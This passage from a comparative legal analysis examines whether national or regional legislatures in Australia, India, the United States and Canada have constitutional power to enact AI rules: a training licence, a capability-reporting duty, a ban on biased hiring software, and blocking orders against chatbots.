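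The comparison with nuclear energy fails at the threshold. Uranium is a different substance from coal, whereas training runs just above and just below the limit do not differ in kind. Developers also keep getting more out of the same amount of computing. If smaller models acquire the same dangerous capabilities, the government will have to lower the limit until the licence covers universities and ordinary software firms, and by then the subject will no longer be distinct. Parliament could define the matter by dangerous capabilities instead, but a developer may not know what a model can do until after training it. This difficulty is the main reason the table puts the licence at 60 per cent and not higher.

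### Australia

Australia's Parliament could use its power over companies to pass nearly all of the Act, and *Work Choices* is the closest precedent for every part except the blocking orders. According to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Litigation notes No. 14* (2006), the majority held that the power also covers the conduct of the people through whom a company acts. Parliament could therefore require both a company and its chief scientist to report a dangerous capability.

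The hiring ban fits the precedent almost exactly. The states had argued that the corporations power did not reach a company's dealings with its "actual or prospective employees", which would include job applicants, but the judges rejected the argument, according to the High Court of Australia's public summary, *State of New South Wales v Commonwealth of Australia* (2006). The government of the day expected the 2005 employment law, which also used some other powers, to cover up to 85 per cent of Australian employees. A ban resting on the corporations power alone would not cover sole traders, partnerships or state government departments. The present government plans a bill on AI standards for early 2027, and Bright Law's *Australian Office of Artificial Intelligence* lists workplace issues among its subjects.

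An opponent's best argument is that the developer is not a trading corporation. The *Work Choices* majority said repeatedly it was not deciding which bodies count as trading corporations. In 2001 judges of the Federal Court, which ranks below the High Court, accepted that the University of Western Australia was one, so a university laboratory would probably need a licence. A charity that trained a large model and sold nothing might not need one.

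Section 51(v), the communications power, supports the blocking orders. An internet provider runs a communication service even on Justice Dixon's narrow reading in *Brislan*, and since 2019 the national communications regulator has had providers block illegal gambling sites. A challenger would do better to argue that blocking a chatbot burdens political discussion than that Parliament lacks the power.

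### Is a chatbot a "like" service?

A Global Legal Post guide to Australian AI law suggests that section 51(v) may support legislation on AI. For a chatbot, that depends on whether software that answers people is a service "like" the post, the telegraph and the telephone.

In some ways a chatbot is more like a telephone than radio was. The user starts the exchange, which Dixon thought essential in *Brislan*. The user also gets a reply and usually expects the exchange to stay private.

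In the High Court of Australia's radio case, Dixon required "individual inter-communication". A chatbot can reply to its user, which radio could not, but it fails his test because it connects a person to a program rather than to another person.

Chief Justice Latham's definition of a message also requires a human sender. A government lawyer could answer that the AI company is the sender, like the clerk who sends a coded telegram without understanding it. The analogy is weak because somebody wrote the telegram, while nobody at the company writes or sees the chatbot's reply.

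Latham's test for the Constitution was looser, however, and required only that something be a communication service. Justices Rich and Evatt described the object of the power as "distant communication carried on according to a systematic plan", which would include a chatbot if communication does not need two people. Justice Starke's test, likeness of means, would include a chatbot most easily, since its answers travel over the same network as phone calls. But instructions to a remotely operated pump also travel over that network, so Starke's test excludes little.

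Parliament can avoid most of this by regulating how the answers are delivered. The connection between the user and the company is a communication service on any reading. *Enacting the New Scheme*, part of a review of media classification by the Australian Law Reform Commission, a government advisory body, concludes that section 51(v) supports laws on content that people sell, screen or distribute online. The commission had films and computer games in mind, but its reasoning depends on how the content reaches the public, not on who made it. Section 51(v) therefore probably (about 80 per cent likely) supports rules on what an online chatbot tells Australians. The section would be a poor basis for the training licence, because a model in training has no users yet, and it would not cover a model run offline on a laptop.

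In most cases the question doesn't matter, because the companies that offer chatbots to the public are trading or foreign corporations, which Parliament can regulate under the corporations power. It would matter for an individual who puts a model online for free. To be sure of covering such people, Parliament could ask the states to refer the subject to it, an option that the commission considered for media classification and thought unnecessary.

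### India

India's Parliament has the residuary power. In the closest precedent, a 1971 case about a national wealth tax that included farmland, the Supreme Court held by four votes to three that Parliament may legislate on any subject not on the state list. No state entry mentions AI or computing, so Parliament has a strong initial case for the training licence and the reporting duty.

The best argument that states can regulate advanced AI comes from *Junglee Games*, in which the Court read the states' power over "Public order" much more broadly than before. If suicides and family debts threaten public order, a model that helps people make weapons surely does too, and Parliament's residuary power does not extend to subjects on the state list. A state could also cite its power over the "Production, supply and distribution of goods", since the Supreme Court decided in 2004 that packaged software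 counts as goods for sales tax.

Parliament can answer the argument about goods by declaring, under Entry 52, that it should control the software industry in the public interest. In the lists printed by India's Ministry of External Affairs, the states' power over industries is subject to that entry. After such a declaration, Entry 33 of the concurrent list lets Parliament regulate the production and sale of the industry's products. The 2024 ruling on industrial alcohol limits the effect of a declaration, but in that case the states had a specific entry for intoxicating liquor, and they have none for software. Entry 7 gives Parliament a similar power over industries it declares necessary for defence.

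Treaties could give Parliament authority that the residuary power and the industries entry do not. Article 253 of the Constitution lets Parliament carry out a treaty, or a decision of an international conference, even if the subject belongs to the states. The Privy Council refused Canada's Parliament this power in 1937. India's Parliament used it in 1981 to pass a national law on air pollution, which implemented decisions of the 1972 Stockholm conference on the environment, even though that conference produced no treaty. A declaration from an international summit on AI might therefore be enough, but the law would have to implement something the summit had decided. A vague promise of cooperation would be weak support for a training licence.

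The hiring ban needs none of this, because employment and "Welfare of labour including conditions of work" are on the concurrent list. Parliament's labour codes use the same entries. The main gap is that "State public services" are on the state list, so a state could object if Parliament told it how to recruit its own officials.

Entry 31, on communications, covers the blocking orders. Parliament already lets the national government order providers to block material online, under a section that the Supreme Court upheld against a free speech challenge in 2015. The Act would need its own provision because the grounds in that section, such as defence and public order, do not include the lack of a licence. A state might cite *Chawla*, the loudspeaker case, but the judges there let states regulate the harmful use of communications equipment, not the running of the network.

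Entry 31 also makes the chatbot question less important than it is in Australia. The entry names broadcasting, so Dixon's requirement of an exchange between individuals cannot apply. If a court still decided that a chatbot was not a "like" form of communication, Parliament could use the residuary power.

### The United States

Congress could almost certainly (above 95 per cent confidence for each) pass the licence, the reporting duty and the hiring ban under its commerce power. It used that power in 1964 to ban discriminatory hiring by private employers, and training a large model is an expensive commercial activity with customers in every state. Congress could not make state officials enforce the Act. The commerce power would also cover the blocking orders, but they would face a serious free speech challenge, like the one that defeated Pennsylvania's blocking law in 2004. American writing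 on federalism and AI therefore concentrates on which level of government ought to act. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) cites the view that states are useful laboratories for AI rules, but that a patchwork is "far from ideal" when the subject crosses state lines.

### What a province or state could pass alone

A province or state could enact the hiring ban in all four countries. Canada's Parliament probably could not enact this part of the law itself, but a provincial ban would cover most workers. In India, a state ban could stand unless it conflicted with a national law, and even then it could survive with the President's assent. Australia's national employment Act displaces state industrial laws but preserves state discrimination laws, so a state ban written to protect applicants from biased software would have a better chance than one written as a rule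 about recruitment.

Regional legislatures could also impose a reporting duty, as American states already do. The British Columbia court's ruling against Clearview AI suggests that a province could apply such a duty to a foreign developer whose business has a real connection with the province.

The training licence is a harder case. Canada's provinces license many businesses, and Wagner accepted that they may keep regulating an activity for their own purposes after Parliament has regulated its national side. But a provincial licence that existed mainly to suppress a public danger might count as criminal law, which only Parliament may make. In 1993 the Supreme Court struck down Nova Scotia's ban on private abortion clinics for that reason. An Indian state could use its own power over industries until Parliament made a declaration, and Australian states can legislate on almost anything that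 a national law does not cover.

The countries differ most on blocking orders. A Canadian province cannot make them, and an Indian state almost certainly cannot, since communications are on the exclusively national list. In Australia the communications power is concurrent, so a state could in principle order providers to block a model, although the national telecommunications laws would probably displace the order. The national Parliament can decide how much room to leave the states. The ALRC recommended that a new classification Act state its intention to cover the whole field, while ALRC's *Commonwealth legislative powers* notes that parts of the existing broadcasting Act expressly allow state laws to operate alongside it. Under the older classification system, Queensland could give a computer game its own rating, which overrode the national board's decision in that state.

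The third step, conflict between valid laws, might matter more to companies than the question of power. In Canada, at least, a stricter provincial rule on hiring would normally apply alongside a national one. In *Canada's AI Coordination Gap*, a memo for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, Naglie (2026) complains that suppliers already have to meet several sets of provincial rules on privacy and government purchasing. He proposes common templates for risk assessments and incident reports, and agreements that each government will accept paperwork prepared for another. These measures need no new head of power and would suit the hiring ban and the reporting duty, but they would not suit the training licence, because a developer could avoid it if even one province stayed out.
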